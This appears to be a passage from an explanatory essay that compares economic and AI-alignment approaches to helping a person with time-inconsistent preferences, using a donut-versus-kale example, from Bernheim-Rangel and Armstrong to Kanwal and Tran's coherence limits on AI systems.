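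It does allow some interventions. Suppose someone saves nothing because they know that next year's self would spend any savings and leave nothing for the year after. Next year's self might welcome a limit on its spending, since without one it will inherit no savings. Rasmusen also describes a proposal by Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla for voluntary smoking licences. A smoker who bought one would face high cigarette taxes later, but the later self would also receive a lump sum large enough to leave it better off overall.

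The Kaldor-Hicks criterion is less strict. It counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. In the second row of the table, one unit of money is worth one unit of utility and there is no interest. Wednesday's self pays 3. Tuesday's self cares half as much about Wednesday's money as about its own, so it gains 1.5 from the payment, which exceeds its loss of 1. Any payment between 2 and 6 would leave nobody worse off, so the assistant should remove the donut. If Wednesday's self had less than 2 to spend, it couldn't fully compensate Tuesday's self, and whether the assistant should remove the donut would depend on when A gets paid.

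This criterion can also justify overruling someone whose preferences are consistent. Suppose another person discounts exponentially by 0.6 per day. At the table, the donut is worth 4 − 3.6 = 0.4 to them, and a day ahead it is worth 0.24, so they order it and eat it. Wednesday's self would still pay up to 6 to prevent this, and Tuesday's self would accept anything above 1. The criterion therefore justifies taking the donut away from a person who wants it on both days when they can choose. Rasmusen proves that this can happen whenever people can't borrow against future income. If they could borrow freely, Tuesday's self could spend Wednesday's money without giving up the donut, and the criterion could then justify intervening only if the person discounted non-exponentially.

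A third method takes a weighted sum of the selves' utilities. With equal weights, removing the donut is worth 1 − 1 + 6 = 6. But if the sum includes only the two selves who have a choice, it is zero. Including Wednesday's self has such a large effect partly because the other two already care about Wednesday. Across all three selves, the harm counts twice and the pleasure only one and a half times.

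The selves' utilities may not be on the same scale either. Doubling all of Tuesday's utilities would leave every choice Tuesday's self makes unchanged, but it would break the tie between Monday and Tuesday in favor of the donut. The present-bias model avoids this problem by assuming that a unit of immediate pleasure is worth the same to every self. Two systems with different goals have no such common unit, and a learner can't separate the size of system 1's rewards from the control cost. Flanigan and Si infer the weights on a person's priorities from their own comparisons, but A would probably give different weights on Monday and at the table.

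### Counting only undisputed choices

Bernheim and Rangel use only the choices on which all of a person's selves agree, so they don't have to weigh the selves against each other. They describe each choice by the options available and the conditions in which the person chooses, such as the time of day or the order of a menu. The conditions may affect the choice, but a helper treats them as irrelevant to how good the options are. Option x counts as better than option y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the conditions.

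Under this criterion, kale is neither better nor worse for A than the donut. It accepts neither of A's answers, whereas Gul and Pesendorfer's standard accepts A's answer on each day. The criterion does settle easier questions. For example, if A never takes a stale donut when a fresh one is available, the assistant should serve the fresh one.

The criterion never goes against a choice the person makes in the situations it covers, and Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other criterion with this property ranks fewer pairs of options. A helper that needs more guidance therefore has to overrule some choices. The criterion may give little guidance even when the person's bias is slight. Suppose someone weights everything after today at 0.95, with no other discounting, and foresees their own choices correctly. The criterion covers every way of splitting a decision into steps, including sequences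 that exploit the bias day after day. It therefore ranks one reward due in 30 days above another due the same day only if the first is more than 4.4 times as large. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that the criterion may be useful for short-term procrastination but not for retirement saving.

They suggest excluding choices in which the person misunderstood the options. American visitors to London sometimes step in front of traffic because they look the wrong way, not because they want to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel argue that cues associated with a drug disrupt how addicts' brains forecast reward, so a helper should rely on choices made without those cues. If the smell of baking made A overestimate how good the donut would taste, the assistant could ignore Tuesday's choice. But if A forecasts the taste correctly and just cares less about Wednesday, there is no misunderstanding to correct.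 To tell these cases apart, the assistant would need evidence from outside A's choices, such as how much A expected to enjoy donuts compared with how much A did.

Another suggestion is to count only decisions that settle everything at once, not those made in stages. This gives the earliest self more authority, but in an odd way. Suppose removing Tuesday's donut costs A 0.5 units on Monday. By Tuesday, A has either paid or not, so only Monday's self can choose between kale with the charge and the donut without it. Monday's self prefers to pay, so kale with the charge counts as better than the donut. Free kale is better still, yet it doesn't count as better than the donut, because Tuesday's self can choose between those two and would take the donut.

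Bernheim and Rangel prove that if people can trade consumption smoothly between dates, as in ordinary saving, the best plan under this version is always the one the first self prefers. The proof depends on the order of the dates, since nobody can choose what to consume in the past. It gives no reason to think that the first self has better judgement.

### Freeze, balance or imitate

A designer could also replace the inconsistent person's goals with a consistent reward function for the helper to pursue. Armstrong (2017), in *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, compares three ways of doing this. The person has a long-term reward R_l and a short-term reward R_s, and on day t acts to maximise

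Σ [γ_l^τ R_l(t + τ) + γ_s^τ R_s(t + τ)]

where the sum runs over the number of days ahead, τ, and γ_s is smaller than γ_l. With a single discount factor, the passing of a day would rescale the whole sum and change nothing. With two, the balance between the rewards depends on how far away they are, and the person starts the count again every day.

Suppose γ_l is 0.99, γ_s is 0.6, and a donut gives A 4 units of short-term reward but takes away 3 units of long-term reward the next day. Today's donut is worth 4 − 2.97 = 1.03, so A eats it. Tomorrow's donut is worth 2.4 − 2.94 = −0.54, so A orders kale for tomorrow.

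Freezing preserves the weights A has today. A helper with these goals would let A have today's donut and then never serve another. After ten days, the short-term reward has 0.6 percent of its original weight, while the long-term reward has 90 percent. Armstrong objects that freezing nearly destroys one of the person's sources of reward.

Balancing gives both rewards the same discount factor. At 0.99, a donut's reward of 4 on any future day exceeds its discounted loss of 2.97. At 0.6, the loss falls to 1.8, which widens the gap. Either way, the helper would serve donuts every day, including days for which A orders kale. Balancing makes A consistent by giving the short-term reward far more influence over long-term plans than A gave it.

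The third repair starts from how the person usually lives. If A eats about two donuts a week, the designer looks for a consistent reward function that leads to about two donuts a week, perhaps fewer if A considers them an indulgence. The helper could still improve on A's own efforts, for example by finding better donuts. Armstrong thinks this suits people because they define themselves largely by what they do and experience. But if A eats two donuts a week only because the canteen moved them next to the till, the helper would preserve the effect of the canteen's decision.

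In a comment on the post, Vanessa Kosoy argued that freezing is correct by definition. An agent that designs a new agent today should give the new agent its own current goals, since doing so best serves those goals. This explains why A would choose to freeze, but not why a helper should agree to do it today. A person who froze the weights tomorrow would get tomorrow's donut as well, and tomorrow's self would prefer that. Kosoy's argument applies equally well on every date, so it gives the helper no reason to pick one date over another.

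### Whether there is a consistent person underneath

A single-reward model assumes that one set of preferences remains once the learner has removed the bias, which would avoid these problems. Infante and colleagues argue that those preferences may not exist. They criticise what Hausman called preference purification, in which economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without error. They say this treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped in a shell of faulty psychology, and that economists assume this agent exists while explaining only the faults in detail.

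One method they criticize is for doctors who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor has the patient's earlier answers to hypothetical questions, but the answers are inconsistent. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed fitting the answers with a model that includes biases, then setting the biases to zero and using the rest of the model to choose the treatment. Evans and colleagues' learner follows the same procedure. It infers a person's utilities and discounting together, then treats only the utilities as what the person wants.

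Infante and colleagues test the doctors' method on a well-known puzzle about risk. Many people prefer a guaranteed $500,000 to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 percent chance of $500,000. In both cases, the riskier option raises the chance of the largest prize by ten percentage points and lowers the chance of winning anything by one. Standard theory therefore requires people to choose the riskier option both times or neither time.

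The model with biases can explain these choices by giving the drop from 100 to 99 percent more weight than the drop from 11 to 10. The doctors' method then corrects the weights as if people had misjudged the probabilities, even though the question states them and people could repeat them correctly. They choose as if they held false beliefs, without holding any. Similarly, a fitted weight of 0.5 shows that A acts as if Wednesday's harm were half as bad, though A may know exactly how bad it will be.

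Perfect reasoning might not make people consistent. Infante and colleagues imagine a SuperReasoner who has Joe's feelings, but with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how cake will affect his health and how much he will enjoy it. If these facts don't determine whether health or enjoyment matters more, he can take whichever food is at the front of the counter without making an error. He could also invent a fixed preference to be consistent, but there would be no reason to say that Joe had it all along.

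System 2 can't simply take the rational agent's place. Infante and colleagues point out that it evolved later than system 1 and may mainly help when system 1 has difficulty. System 2 need not have a complete set of preferences of its own.

They accept that people make mistakes. If two energy companies sell the same electricity and someone picks the more expensive tariff, it is reasonable to call this an error because the prices can be ranked objectively. Apples and chocolate bars have no such ranking. They would also accept the doctors' method if its users claimed only to be tidying inconsistent data to reach a decision. Similarly, an economist who maps unemployment has to give someone with two homes a single address, but doesn't claim to have discovered where that person really lives.

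*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without assuming an inner agent. It defines a person's purified preferences as those they would have if their attitudes were coherent but otherwise as close as possible to their actual ones. Suppose A intends to stay healthy, believes this requires kale and intends to eat the donut. Dropping either intention would make A coherent, and it isn't obvious which is the smaller change. The paper acknowledges that several coherent versions of a person may be equally close. It suggests treating purified preferences as evidence about what is good for someone, which other evidence could supplement.

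Sugden's criticism applies less to Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, because it ranks options by people's choices and doesn't need hidden preferences. *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics (2021)* argues that, with some rethinking, their framework withstands the criticism. But the criterion still leaves cases like A's undecided.

Sugden's more radical alternative is to judge arrangements by the opportunities they give people instead of by how well off people are. Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) responds to Sugden's criticisms and argues that this approach has limitations of its own. A's case suggests one. Monday's self wants the opportunity to remove the donut for good, but can't have it if Tuesday's self has the opportunity to bring the donut back. The assistant can't give both selves what they want, so it still has to choose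 between them.

A may still have a settled preference despite this criticism. A might think carefully about donuts on many different days, hungry and full, and reach the same view each time. But the learner would need evidence of that agreement, and a model that fits A's choices after adding a bias doesn't provide it.

### Coherence as a goal for AI systems

In some recent work on AI alignment, the system's task is to encourage or protect coherence among a person's preferences rather than to find it. Kanwal and Tran divide these preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. They argue that all four change over time, partly through contact with AI systems, and that a system should therefore improve people's lives within certain limits, including one on conflict between the layers.

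They suggest measuring conflict by how differently the person would act under each layer. Suppose A would choose the donut with 90 percent probability when acting on short-term wants, and kale with the same probability when acting on values. One of the measures they propose, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 when two layers agree completely and 1 when they never lead to the same action. In this example it is 0.53. The system adds up the conflict over time, with less weight on later dates if appropriate, and must keep the total below a set limit.

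An assistant could bring A's conflict down to zero by helping A to enjoy kale, persuading A to stop caring about health, taking away the donut, or taking away the kale. All four are equally good by this measure, but Kanwal and Tran clearly prefer some to others. In their example, someone works longer hours to support their family and ends up neglecting them, and their solution is to change the work so that it serves the family again. This gives priority to the deeper commitment, which is the same judgement as siding with Monday's self.

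Kanwal and Tran add a second limit, based on whether the person, looking back with their final preferences, would approve of how things went. If the assistant had turned A into someone who loves donuts and doesn't worry about health, A would probably approve, so the researchers also want limits on how far a system may shift people's preferences and beliefs. These limits would rule out the worst ways of making A coherent, but a designer has to decide how strict to make them. Their proposal is a mathematical sketch that they haven't tested on people.

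Carroll and colleagues proposed a stricter rule for AI systems that can change what people want. As Kanwal and Tran describe it, a system may act only in ways that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function the person might have. Doing nothing always passes this test, so they expect that a system following the rule would often do nothing. Their own limit on conflict can instead rule out doing nothing if it is set low enough, because it counts the conflict A had before the assistant arrived.
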